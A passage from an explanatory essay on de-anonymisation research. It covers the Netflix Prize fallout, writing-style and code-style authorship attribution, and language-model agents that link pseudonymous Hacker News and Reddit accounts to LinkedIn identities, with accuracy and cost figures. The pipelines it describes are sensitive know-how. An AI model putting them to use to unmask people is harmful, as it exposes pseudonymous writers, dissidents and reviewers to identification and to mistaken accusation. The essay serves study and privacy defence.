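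These were closed-world results. The researchers also tried two groups of 5,000 callers with only 3,750 people in common. Matching everyone gave 1,672 correct pairs and 3,328 wrong ones, a precision of 33%. When they gave the algorithm the number of shared people so it could drop the least plausible pairs, precision rose only to 36%, and the number of correct pairs fell to 1,340. An attacker would need a much stricter rule to trust any single match.

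Coarser data protected people more here than noise would have protected Netflix's subscribers. Recording phone locations by district (237) instead of by antenna (1,211) cut matching accuracy from 21.1% to 4.4%, though 2,070 people were still correctly matched. An attacker who knows exact times can identify people from their locations far more easily. *No silver bullet*, a reply to Cavoukian and Castro, cites a study in which two randomly chosen points in space and time singled out more than half of the users, and notes that the two points were likely to be home and work.

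### What Netflix did next

Narayanan and Shmatikov had put out a first draft two weeks after the release. Netflix called their claims "absolutely without merit", and on 6 August 2009 it announced a second contest, whose data would include demographic facts about customers as well as their viewing. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, contacted Netflix that October. Subscribers also sued under a federal law that, according to AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010), bars video rental firms from publicly sharing customers' film preferences.

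On 12 March 2010, Netflix announced in *Netflix Prize Update* (Hunt, 2010) that it had settled the lawsuit and dropped the contest. The FTC closed its investigation the same day without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law. According to the closing letter (Mithal, 2010), Netflix had promised to give any future data only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use, and to add safeguards against re-identification.

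Three days later Narayanan and Shmatikov (2010), in *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper*, called the cancellation sad and offered to help. They thought a safe contest would probably need an online system that let researchers analyse the data without downloading it. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, commented that Netflix had no reason to take the risk. He expected companies to stop publishing such files and to let small, vetted teams work on them under contract, which is close to what Netflix had promised the FTC.

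By 2019 researchers had re-identified people from credit card records, browsing histories, DNA and much else. In a retrospective that year, Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that companies should have to show that nobody can link their anonymised data to individuals, instead of waiting for critics to show that somebody can, because attacks only improve. They still saw some use in removing names, mainly because it makes employees less tempted to look people up.

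For data that leaves the company, they preferred differential privacy, which adds measured noise to results so that no single person's data can change them much. A number called epsilon limits that change. The risk grows in proportion to e^epsilon, and researchers usually accept an epsilon of about 1. Apple's version allowed an epsilon of 16 per day, which makes the risk more than a million times greater than at 1. They called it "differential privacy theater".

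## Can writing style identify an author among thousands?

In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried to determine who wrote twelve of the Federalist Papers, essays supporting the American constitution that appeared in 1787 and 1788 under the shared pen name "Publius". They compared how often Alexander Hamilton and James Madison used small words such as "upon". As *Authorship identification* (2021) recounts, their results supported the historian Douglass Adair's view that Madison wrote all twelve. Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates, both of whom had written other essays on the same subject. An online attacker may have 100,000 candidates, and the true author's known writing may be about a different subject from the anonymous text.

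### What counts as style

Function words such as "upon", "the" and "of" carry little meaning of their own, so writers need them whatever the subject. Writers also use them so often that they rarely think about which one to pick. Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro (2014) measured the order of these words by estimating how likely each one is to appear soon after another. This can distinguish two people who use "the" and "of" equally often but in different constructions.

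In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, Narayanan gives the choice between "since" and "because" as an example of a stylistic marker. Suppose Ann picks "since" 80% of the time and Ben 30%. An anonymous text with four uses of "since" and one of "because" is about 14 times as likely to come from Ann as from Ben (0.8⁴ × 0.2 against 0.3⁴ × 0.7). A text twice as long with the same proportions would be about 200 times as likely.

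Most people's writing differs less than Ann's and Ben's, and Narayanan says such a marker typically gives under one bit of information. Picking one author out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so an attacker needs at least 17 such markers, and in practice many more, because markers give some of the same information.

Other common features are word lengths, vocabulary range, punctuation, misspellings and the order of parts of speech. Sequences of two to five characters are also popular because they capture spelling, word endings and punctuation without grammatical analysis, though they capture topics too. To capture sentence structure, software builds a tree of each sentence's grammar and counts the patterns in it.

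### 100,000 blogs

Before 2012, researchers using style alone had distinguished at most about 300 authors. Narayanan and colleagues raised this to 100,000, using blogs that the data company Spinn3r had released to researchers. They held out three random posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous and tried to find the blog they came from. The average blog had 20 posts to learn from.

The best method combined nearest neighbour with regularised least squares classification, which gives each author a set of weights w that minimises

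sum of (w·x − y)² + λ|w|²

Here x is the list of features for a post, and y is 1 for her posts and −1 for everyone else's. The second term keeps the weights small, so that one odd post doesn't have too much influence on the model of her style. The combination beat either method alone.

The 20% first-guess success rate mentioned earlier rose to about 35% when the right author only had to be among the top 20. Random guessing would succeed 0.001% and 0.02% of the time, respectively. With 40 to 50 known posts, the first guess was right 30 to 35% of the time. A shortlist of 20 is useful because the attacker can check clues the program didn't use, such as the subject or the author's city. The police could ask the blog host when each of the 20 had logged in.

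In the harder test, the researchers used 3.5 million Google profiles to find about 2,000 pairs of blogs that shared an author. They took one blog from each pair and searched for the other among the remaining 99,999 blogs. The program's first guess was right about 12% of the time. When it could decline to guess, precision rose above 50%, compared with over 80% in the easier test, and recall halved. Out of 100 anonymous blogs, an attacker would therefore name at most about 12 authors and get about six right. Both tests were closed-world, meaning the true author was always among the candidates.

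### Changing the medium

*Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016) tested whether writing style can identify an author across different media. Each author had written at least 10,000 words in each of two media, and each test had at most 50 candidates. The study split all the text into 500-word documents. Accuracy was 83.5% when the known and anonymous writing came from the same medium, and 34.3% when they came from different media.

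To see why, the researchers measured how much an author's features changed between media. The average distance between a person's blog and tweets was 2,704, compared with 723 between two halves of the same blog. Dropping the features that changed most cut accuracy from 37.6% to about 31% in a test with ten candidates. Those features were often the ones that best told people apart. Using only function words didn't help either.

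Three other repairs did help:

- Adding other people's tweets to the training data teaches the model what is normal on Twitter, so it stops treating dropped words and abbreviations as one person's quirk.
- If the anonymous account is long enough, the attacker can split it into 500-word pieces and average the results.
- With more text still, he can train one model on the blogs and another on the tweets, let each attribute the other's texts, and multiply the two probabilities. The two models tend to make different mistakes.

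These methods raised accuracy to as much as 70%, but the larger gains need several thousand words of anonymous text.

More recent work also finds that varied training data helps. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, collected stories, reviews and forum posts from a German fan fiction site and tested whether a program could tell if two texts shared an author. For each of their stylistic features they calculated

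stability = 1 − (variation within an author across genres / variation between authors)

A positive score means that a feature varies less when one person changes genre than it does from person to person. About 80% of the features had positive scores, but only 48% did between reviews and stories. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma trained on a mixture of genres, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.77 when comparing reviews with forum posts, nearly as high as when comparing forum posts with each other.

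A long gap between texts was a bigger obstacle. F1 fell from 0.90 for reviews less than a year apart to 0.69 for reviews nine to ten years apart. If half the pairs share an author, a program that always answers "same author" gets 0.67, so an attacker with only decade-old reviews would do little better than that. F1 for stories and forum posts fell by only about 0.08 over the same period, although it started lower.

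### Very short texts

A tweet from 2009 had at most 140 characters, which is too few for most stylistic habits to show. Almishari, Kaafar and colleagues (2014), in *Are 140 Characters Enough?*, got round this by pooling tweets. They counted only letters, or pairs of letters, and chose the user U with the highest value of

sum of log P(letter pair | U)

over all the pairs in the anonymous tweets. This is the same sum as for Ann and Ben, with 676 letter pairs instead of two words.

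Among 8,262 people who had each tweeted at least 2,000 times in about six months, 100 anonymous tweets were enough to rank the right user first 95% of the time. With only five tweets, the right user was in the top ten 67% of the time. Among 10,000 less active users, the 100-tweet success rate was 87%.

Those figures are probably too high, because the researchers split each user's tweets at random, so tweets from one conversation could land in both the history and the test. A fairer test used 14 people who had publicly admitted to running two accounts, often one personal and one on a particular subject. The method correctly matched all 14 among thousands of other users once it had more than 20 anonymous tweets. But the sample is small, and a method that works 80% of the time would match all 14 about once in 23 attempts.

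### Real pseudonyms

Overdorf and Greenstadt also ran tests on three people who had really hidden their identities. Daniel Lyons wrote a blog as "Fake Steve Jobs", Ian Schafer tweeted as the empty chair from Clint Eastwood's speech at the 2012 Republican convention, and the novelist Catherine Webb, who also writes as Kate Griffin, tweeted as Claire North. Each program chose among ten candidates, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

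| Pseudonym | Each document alone | Averaged | With mixed training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Steve Jobs | 70% | 100% | 87% |
| Invisible Obama (the chair) | 3% | 0% | 22% |
| Claire North | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The New York Times named Lyons in 2007 and the other two came forward themselves, so stylometry didn't unmask any of the three. Based on the test, the method would have picked Lyons if he had already been on a list of ten suspects, but it would have picked the wrong person for the other two. All three were writing in character, which may explain the failures. Averaging made the results for the chair worse, because it helps only if the individual guesses tend towards the right person.

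The Federalist attribution is a real identification and a firmer one, because the disputed papers had only two plausible authors, who wrote in the same genre on the same subject. The result also agreed with a historian's independent judgement. But neither man can confirm it, and a method that chooses only between Hamilton and Madison could not identify a third author.

### Training a network to recognise authors

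Researchers who count features of a text must choose those features in advance. Researchers now often train a neural network to produce embeddings in which texts by the same person are close together. Reddit comments are well suited to this training because each one carries a username. One Reddit collection, MUD, has 321.7 million posts by 1.07 million users, according to *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026).

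In one common form of training, the network sees a text A, another text P by the same author, and a text N by someone else. Training reduces

loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. If P is 0.6 away from A, N is 0.5 away and m is 0.2, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero when N is at least 0.2 further away than P. Like the linkage function described earlier, the finished network works on people who weren't in its training data.

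Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen trained a network to distinguish between texts by different authors in the same conversation, so that it would learn style instead of topic. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the resulting embeddings depended less on content than earlier ones. Other researchers hide the words that carry most of the meaning, or train on artificial paraphrases that change the style and keep the content.

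*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on English texts. The first column of scores below shows how well each method finds other texts by the same author. A method would score 100 if the right author always came first and 50 if the right author always came second. The second column shows how well each method matches texts by style, including when a decoy shares their topic.

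| Method | Finding the author | Matching by style |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR, trained on Reddit authors | 77.6 | 19.8 |
| StyleDistance, trained on paraphrases | 49.6 | 44.0 |
| E5, a general-purpose embedding | 49.9 | 15.8 |
| Short sequences, such as letters or words | 51.0 | 13.7 |
| Function words | 43.1 | 14.5 |

LUAR finds authors far better than the older methods, but StyleDistance is much better at ignoring topic. Some of LUAR's lead therefore probably comes from what people write about. This may not matter to an attacker whose target keeps writing about the same topics.

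It is still an open question whether style can be fully separated from topic. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) says that a single network usually mixes the two, which limits how well it transfers to new settings. By contrast, *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) found an almost perfect correlation between StyleDistance and SADIRI, another embedding, and inferred that SADIRI also organises texts mainly by style. The decoy test seems to me better evidence than this correlation, since two embeddings could also correlate because they share leftover topic information.

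Large candidate sets remain difficult for general-purpose models. Huang and colleagues tested 47 neural models, without extra training, on texts in ten languages. More than half of the texts were no longer than 100 tokens (words or parts of words). With about 21,800 candidate texts, the best model placed a text by the right author in its top five 25.8% of the time, compared with 19.7% for simple character counts.

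The best model looked much stronger when it only had to decide whether two texts shared an author. It wrongly accepted 7.6% of pairs by different authors and wrongly rejected 7.6% of pairs by the same author. But at that error rate, an attacker who used it to search all 21,800 candidates would get about 1,650 false matches.

### Naming an author from one text

The strongest results now come from large language models that get no history and no list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the author in training.

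Their most convincing test used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote which, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, a former programme chair of the conference, ran this test himself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, did so 5% of the time.

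The researchers then gave Fable the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, and its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable therefore identified about nine in ten of the reviewers who were on it.

Fable also named the username behind 31% of new Reddit comments. Its accuracy was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year and 2% for users with none. Asking a model beforehand how familiar it was with a username predicted its success better than counting the user's posts did. Fable also did better on longer texts. It identified who wrote 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, though each group had only about 30 stories.

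This attacker loses a much smaller share of its correct answers by abstaining when unsure than the one in 2012 did. Fable was right on 27% of the public texts. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right. An attacker who kept only those answers would still have about four fifths of the correct ones.

Much of this isn't style in the sense Mosteller and Wallace meant. Given five keywords describing a new paper and asked for two people who worked on that problem, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12% of 34 papers. Given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%, and when it saw the full text and had to name the author, it succeeded for 76%. The 23-point gain from the full text could come from style, citations or technical details. In public peer reviews, Fable named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the rest.

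### When an AI helps with the writing

If many people let the same chatbot polish their prose, their styles should become more alike, and a program that compares texts should more often attribute different people's writing to the same author. Kiefer and colleagues tested for this in their German data by comparing texts from 2023 to 2025 with texts from three earlier periods. They found no consistent drop in performance, and forum posts were easiest to match in the most recent period. However, they didn't know which texts AI had helped to write, and fan fiction writers tend to dislike AI-generated work, so the data may have contained little of it.

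Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 public peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected. The models identified the reviewer in only 1 to 4% of those. Excluding the flagged reviews raised Opus 5.5's accuracy from 15% to 28%. Having an AI reword human-written text protected the writer less, probably because the writer's ideas and references remained.

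## Can source code identify its programmer?

The rules of a programming language leave many ways to write a program that does a given job. Programmers differ, for example, in whether they indent with tabs or spaces, and whether they split a task into many short functions or write one long one. Researchers have studied such habits since the 1980s, but until 2015 their largest experiment had covered only 46 programmers, and they identified the right one 67% of the time. In 2015, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues identified the right programmer out of 1,600 about 93% of the time in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*.

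### How the 2015 method works

The researchers measured three kinds of features. Layout features describe white space, such as the share of tabs and blank lines and whether an opening brace gets its own line. Lexical features describe the words and symbols, such as which names and keywords appear, how common comments are and how long the lines are. Syntactic features describe how the parts of the program nest inside one another.

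To get the syntactic features, software turns each function into an abstract syntax tree, which is a diagram of its grammar. Take this function in the C language, which returns the larger of two numbers:

```
int larger(int a, int b) {
    if (a > b) return a;
    return b; }
```

The function is at the top of the tree. Its name, its two inputs and its body are below it. The body splits into two branches, an "if" statement and a "return" statement. The "if" statement splits into the condition "a > b" and the "return" that runs when the condition is true. The names a and b are at the tips.

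Another programmer might write the body as "return a > b ? a : b;", using C's shorthand for choosing between two values. That function gives the same answers, but its tree has no "if". Changing the spacing or comments wouldn't affect either tree, and renaming the variables would change only the tips.

The researchers counted how often each kind of syntax tree node appeared, how deep it sat, and which pairs of nodes were directly connected, such as an "if" inside a function body. The pairs were the most useful features, and in most cases they worked about as well alone as the full set. In a test with 62 programmers, accuracy was 98% with all the features, 96% with only the syntactic features and 89% without the syntactic features.

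For 250 programmers, this produced about 120,000 features, many of them words that occur in only a few files. A model could learn that an odd variable name belongs to one person just because it turned up once in her training files. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept only features with a positive information gain:

information gain = H(programmer) − H(programmer, once the feature is known)

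H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty measured in bits. With 250 equally likely programmers, it is about 8 bits. If half of them always use tabs and half always use spaces, knowing which one a file uses leaves 125 candidates and reduces the entropy to about 7 bits, a gain of one bit. A keyword that everybody uses equally often has zero gain. Only 928 features passed, of which 55% were lexical, 44% syntactic and 1% layout.

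The classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training files. Each fork in a tree splits the files by whichever of a few randomly chosen features best separates the programmers. One fork might send files with many short functions to the left and all others to the right. An anonymous file follows these forks down each tree to a programmer's name, and the classifier picks the name that the most trees reach. Because the trees learned from different files and features, many of their mistakes cancel out.

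The attacker can also use the share of votes to decide when to abstain. In a test with 30 candidates, the researchers added 420 files by 30 strangers, and no stranger's file got more than 14.7% of the votes for any candidate. A 15% threshold rejected all the strangers' files and gave up only four correct answers out of 150. However, the highest-scoring stranger's file was only one tree's vote below the threshold.

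### Why a programming contest flatters the method

The files came from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which thousands of people solved the same problems under a time limit. Each programmer had nine files, averaging 70 lines. The classifier was trained on eight and tested on whether it could attribute the ninth, which solved a problem not covered by the training files.

| Candidates | Problems | Correct |
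|---|---|---|
| 250 from the 2014 contest | Same nine for everyone | 95.1% |
| 250 from the 2012 contest | Same nine for everyone | 96.8% |
| 250 from several years | Mixed | 98.0% |
| 1,600 from several years | Mixed | 92.8% |

The 2012 test reused the features chosen on the 2014 files, so those features weren't specific to one group of people. The paper's abstract gives 94% accuracy for the 1,600 programmers, but its results report 92.8%. The often-quoted 98% comes from mixed problems. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have recognised traces of those problems as well as the people.

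The method identified programmers more accurately when the problems were harder and the programmers more skilled. Among 62 contestants who had solved 14 problems, it was right 99.3% of the time on the seven harder problems and 95.6% on the seven easier ones. Among 62 contestants who had solved only seven, it was right 91.2% of the time. Simple problems may leave little room for individual solutions, and better programmers may have more settled habits. But the better contestants also wrote longer files, which could explain part of the difference.

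Setting everyone the same problems stops a classifier from relying on topic, but in other ways a contest makes the attacker's job unusually easy. Every file is a complete program by one person, with no edits by colleagues, no imposed house style and little borrowed code. The attacker also has eight known files of the same kind as the anonymous one, written under the same time pressure. A contestant who starts every solution from her own template would be easy to spot, but she wouldn't use that template at work.

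### Compiled programs

Most software reaches its users in compiled form, as instructions for a processor. Compiling removes comments and layout, and usually variable names. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, much the same team (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2018) showed that attackers can still look for a programmer's habits. They used disassemblers, which list the processor instructions in readable form, and then a decompiler, which reconstructs something like the original C code, although 70 lines typically came back as about 900. They built syntax trees from the decompiled code and trained a random forest as before.

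Code from 100 programmers yielded 705,000 features, and a random forest trained on all of them identified the right programmer only slightly more than 30% of the time. Filtering by information gain left under 2,000 features, and removing those that duplicated each other left 53. With those 53, accuracy rose to 96%. Among 600 programmers, it was 83%. Schneier (2016), in *De-Anonymizing Users from their Coding Styles*, quotes an earlier version of the work that reached only 52% for 600.

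Compilers can also rewrite a program to make it faster, which changes its structure further. This optimisation lowered accuracy for 100 programmers from 96% to between 89% and 93%. Removing symbols, mainly function names that a compiler leaves in the file, reduced accuracy by 24 points.

These results are surprising because a decompiled program looks little like its source. Their features had an average similarity of 0.35, where 1 means identical. But when the researchers trained a model to predict the original features from the decompiled ones, the similarity rose to 0.81. The compiler changes the traces of a programmer's habits in regular ways, so a model can partly undo the changes.

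The method was 65% accurate on object files compiled from the public code of 50 GitHub users. The researchers also tested it on 13 programs by four members of a leaked hacker forum, Nulled.IO. It attributed three members' programs correctly and classified the fourth member's only program as the work of an unknown author, but the test is too small to estimate an accuracy rate.

When Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiment in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, accuracy fell from 96% to 63% for 100 programmers and from 99% to 82% for 20. They then examined which features had mattered most. One of the disassemblers treats every byte of a file as an instruction, including stored text and file names. Of the 33 influential features from this disassembler, 29 were data that it had misread as code. Six of those came from the name of the source file, which included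 the contestant's username, so the classifier was partly identifying programmers by their usernames.

When Ali and colleagues limited that disassembler to real instructions, accuracy for 20 programmers fell from 82% to 68%, and to between 54% and 57% for optimised programs. A random guess would be right 5% of the time, so a good deal of personal style seems to survive. Some of the misread data is also fair evidence, because a real attacker could use any function names the programmer hadn't stripped. The usernames were there only because of how the contest files were stored, so they are not fair evidence.

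The replication can't show that the original experiment had the same fault. The 2018 data wasn't public, so Ali and colleagues had to choose their own contestants, and they used 200 features because 53 worked poorly. Accuracy also varied between 70% and 89% across groups of 20. Still, 63% is a safer estimate than 96% for 100 programmers, though even the 63% includes the misread data.

### Code from shared projects

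The 2015 result for source code has had a partial replication too. For a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Watson (2019), in *Source Code Stylometry and Authorship Attribution for Open Source*, took 250 contestants with nine files each and measured the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, so a method with 90% precision and 45% recall has an F1 of 0.6. When a classifier names exactly one person for every file, and the score covers all files together, F1 equals the share of correct answers, so Watson's F1 can be compared with the original 0.98. Watson got 0.71, although one chapter of the thesis gives 0.74. To save time and memory, Watson used a simpler parser that ignored everything inside a statement, which may explain much of the gap. In a second test, Watson used all the files from the 250 contestants who had submitted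 the most files in 2012, about 68 each, and the score rose to 0.88.

Watson then tried to identify who had written individual functions in 37 open-source projects on GitHub, each with 3 to 37 active developers. The classifier was right about 75% of the time when trained on other functions from the same project. But an attacker will rarely have such training data because, as Watson points out, someone who contributes to a project anonymously is unlikely to have also contributed to it under their own name.

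For a more realistic test, Watson trained only on the developers' work elsewhere.

| Project | Candidates | Correct | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 6 | 35% | 17% |
| Ethereum | 5 | 22% | 20% |
| TrinityCore (a game engine) | 7 | 21% | 14% |

The Ethereum failure shows how a classifier can go wrong when some developers have much more training code than others. One developer wrote 56% of the training functions, and the classifier repeatedly attributed test functions to him. Another wrote 61% of the test functions, but the classifier attributed fewer than 1% of those to him because the training data contained little of his other work.

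Watson blames a "genre problem". A novelist uses "the" and "of" as much in a mystery as in a romance, but the constructions a programmer uses depend largely on the task. The Bitcoin developer whom the classifier recognised best often worked on the program's graphical interface, unlike the others, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise his job more than his style. Methods for identifying prose writers showed a similar weakness across blogs, Twitter and Reddit.

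Many contributions to shared files are only a few lines long. Watson describes a 2018 study by Dauber and colleagues, who used GitHub's records to split shared files into fragments by author. Among 104 programmers, they attributed single fragments correctly about 50% of the time. Grouping about 30 fragments by the same person raised this to about 90%. Grouping helps an attacker identify the person behind an anonymous account with a long record, but not the author of a single anonymous patch. The 90% figure may also be too high, because fragments from one project could appear in both the training and the test data.

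Many projects also run a program that formats all code the same way. According to *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification*, this reduced accuracy in identifying programmers from 68% to 53%. Minification, which shortens code by removing whatever the computer doesn't need, reduced it to 50%.

### Neural models

In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) took seven neural models pretrained on large amounts of code and fine-tuned them on about 12,000 snippets by 463 developers. The models outperformed an earlier neural method but struggled with snippets shorter than 200 tokens and with problems that most people solve in the same way.

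On solutions from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, the models named the right author for 64% of C++ snippets and 94% of C# ones, even though there were about 30 times as many C++ snippets. The researchers think the C++ solutions were too alike to tell apart reliably. The number of authors may matter more, since 142 people wrote the C++ snippets and only four wrote the C# ones. One of those four wrote up to 56 of the roughly 96 C# snippets, so always naming that person could have been right 58% of the time.

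General-purpose chatbots can identify a program's author with no training on the candidates. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro one known file from each of 500 C++ programmers on GitHub. The files wouldn't all fit in one prompt, so the researchers ran a tournament. They split the candidates into groups of up to 12, had the model pick the best match in each group, and repeated this with the winners, which cut the field from 500 to 42, then to 4, then to 1.

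Gemini identified the right programmer 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 66% of the time. With Gemini, the right programmer survived the first round 92% of the time and the second 79%. Among 686 Java programmers, the best result was 68.7%. A random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time or less. These models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

The test was still closed-world, and the model had to pick a winner in each round. Choi and colleagues used only repositories with a single contributor and more than eight files, so the known and anonymous files could come from the same project. Given Watson's results, the models may have recognised some projects rather than their programmers.

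### What AI assistants leave behind

An attacker who trains a model on someone's recent code may now be training it partly on code written by AI, which is hard to separate from the person's own. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) found that many developers who used GitHub's assistant, Copilot, left only a short note such as "Co-authored by Copilot", which doesn't show whether Copilot finished one line or wrote the whole file.

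Assistants also seem to be making people's code more alike. *code-transformed* (2026) found that, across more than 20,000 GitHub repositories linked to research papers, the share of Python function names with underscores between words, as in "find_user", rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. An earlier version, *code_transformed* (2025), also reported fewer variable names that end in a digit or consist of a single letter, both of which most language models avoid. Neither trend proves that AI was the cause. The rise from 41% to 50% also doesn't make programmers harder to tell apart, because a habit that half of them have distinguishes them at least as well as one that 41% have.

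*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found less diverse naming in newer repositories across six programming languages. But in five of the six, programmers who were closer in the collaboration network still named things more similarly. Those similarities could help an attacker work out which group of collaborators a programmer belongs to, even if they don't identify her.

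Code written entirely by a model contains patterns specific to that model. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports a classifier that correctly identified which of 20 models wrote a sample nearly 90% of the time. If the 20 models are equally popular, knowing which one somebody used gives about 4.3 bits of information about their identity, far fewer than the about 17 bits needed to pick out one person among 100,000.

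AI help may hide a programmer less than it hides a writer if she edits the code herself, since her edits may preserve more of her style. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) examined 219 recorded programming sessions, in which people heavily reworked the assistant's code. In the writing sessions, they kept AI-written prose almost word for word. If a programmer accepts whole files from an assistant unread, her code is probably more like the AI-written peer reviews, whose authors the models could rarely name.

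No published study seems to have repeated the 2015 experiment on AI-assisted code, so nobody knows how much accuracy has fallen. A programmer's habits in names, spacing and the wording of individual statements probably disappear first, because assistants supply them. How a programmer divides up a large task may last longer. People can also deliberately use language models to disguise their code. Pordanesh and Tan (2026) tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*.

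### Malware authors and dissidents

Investigators would like to use code stylometry to identify who wrote a piece of malware, and American defence researchers have funded work on identifying hackers. Caliskan and colleagues think that style could add to other evidence but is unlikely to provide a "smoking gun". Malware often has several authors, and its code may be encrypted or heavily scrambled, which their experiments didn't cover. Investigators also need other code known to be by the culprit, and a hacker has good reason not to publish any.

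The same method could expose people who write software that their governments forbid. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite an Iranian programmer sentenced to death in 2012 because pornographic websites had used his photo-sharing software. Watson describes the 2014 arrest in Beijing of Xu Dong, who had helped build a tool for getting around China's internet censorship and promoted it from an anonymous Twitter account. There is no sign that stylometry was used in either case.

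Dissidents who write open-source software may be easier to identify than malware authors. Malware authors can make their code unreadable, but open-source contributors have to write code that other volunteers can read and fix. They may also have years of work on GitHub under their own names, which a government could compare with their anonymous code.

Mistakes matter in both cases, and Ali and colleagues warn that the authorities may not understand how common they are. At 63% accuracy, police who arrested the best match among 100 suspects would have the wrong person more than a third of the time, even if the real author was always on the list.

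## How do language models link accounts from free text?

The Netflix attack needed a table of films, star ratings and dates, but most of what people write online is free text. Identifying the person behind a forum account meant reading its posts, noticing a hospital in one and a marathon in another, and looking for someone who fitted both. The two reporters who found Thelma Arnold worked this way. Stylometry can handle ordinary prose, but it is designed to ignore the subject matter. Lermen and colleagues used language models to read the posts and search for a match, relying mainly on the content.

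A patient investigator could always have done the same, so the models mainly change how much effort it takes. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that American law uses the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when facts about them are public but hard to collect. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly in 2014, when it ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt.

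### The four stages

Lermen and colleagues kept the outline of the Netflix attack and added language models to it.

| Stage | Netflix attack | Language-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Not needed, since ratings are already numbers | A model reads the posts and writes a short profile |
| Search | Score every record and take the best | Turn each profile into an embedding and keep the nearest 15 to 100 |
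| Reason | None | A model compares the shortlist with the target and picks the likeliest match |
| Calibrate | Name the best record only if its lead is large | Rank the guesses by how plausible a model finds them, and keep the top ones |

In the extract stage, the model drops remarks that could have come from anybody and keeps facts that should still hold years later, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.

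Language models are too slow and expensive to compare everyone with everyone. Checking 987 people against 89,000 accounts would take about 88 million comparisons. A search stage therefore narrows the candidates first, using embeddings, which are cheaper but less precise. In a test on Reddit, the right account was the nearest one for about 60% of users and among the nearest 15 for about 80%. A model that then chooses from those 15 can find the right account for many of the users whose nearest match was wrong, but it can't link more than about 80% of users in total.

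Embeddings are also a poor guide to whether a match exists at all. Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users with and without a true match, sorted them by how close their nearest candidate was, and got an order barely better than random. In two of their experiments, they instead asked the model how confident it was in each match. In a third, they ran a tournament in which a model saw two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. Each match earned a rating r from its wins and losses, under the rule

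probability that match A beats match B = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

A guess rated one point higher than its opponent should win 73% of the time. Fifteen rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each were enough to rank nearly 5,000 guesses, whereas comparing every pair would have taken 12.5 million comparisons. Only an attacker with many targets can use this method, because the tournament ranks guesses about different people against each other.

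### Agents on the open web

In the first experiment, the researchers skipped this pipeline, gave an agent with web search a description of each person, and asked it for a name. The targets were 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model wrote each description by summarising the user's posts, removing names, handles, web addresses and other direct identifiers but keeping employers, places and interests.

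The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

Two smaller tests on Reddit went less well. Of 25 academics whose usernames had contained their real names, the agent identified 13 and misidentified five. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page to get advice on a résumé, it identified nine and misidentified one. Many of the résumé posters had written about little except software engineering in general, which leaves few clues once the direct identifiers are removed.

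These tests can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, and they produce only one pair of precision and recall figures. To get more detailed results, the researchers ran the four stages on fixed sets of accounts.

### One LinkedIn profile, 89,000 accounts

The largest of these tests involved matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Every profile had a true match in the set. Embeddings alone linked 4.4% of people at 99% precision. Recall at the same precision rose to 45.1% when a model chose from the nearest 100 accounts and a stronger model checked the choice. That is about 445 correct links, plus four or five wrong ones.

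Longer reasoning helped most when the attacker could accept very few false matches. At 90% precision, the stronger model's recall was about the same with brief or long reasoning (55.0% and 54.2%). At 99% precision, longer reasoning raised its recall from 36.0% to 45.1%.

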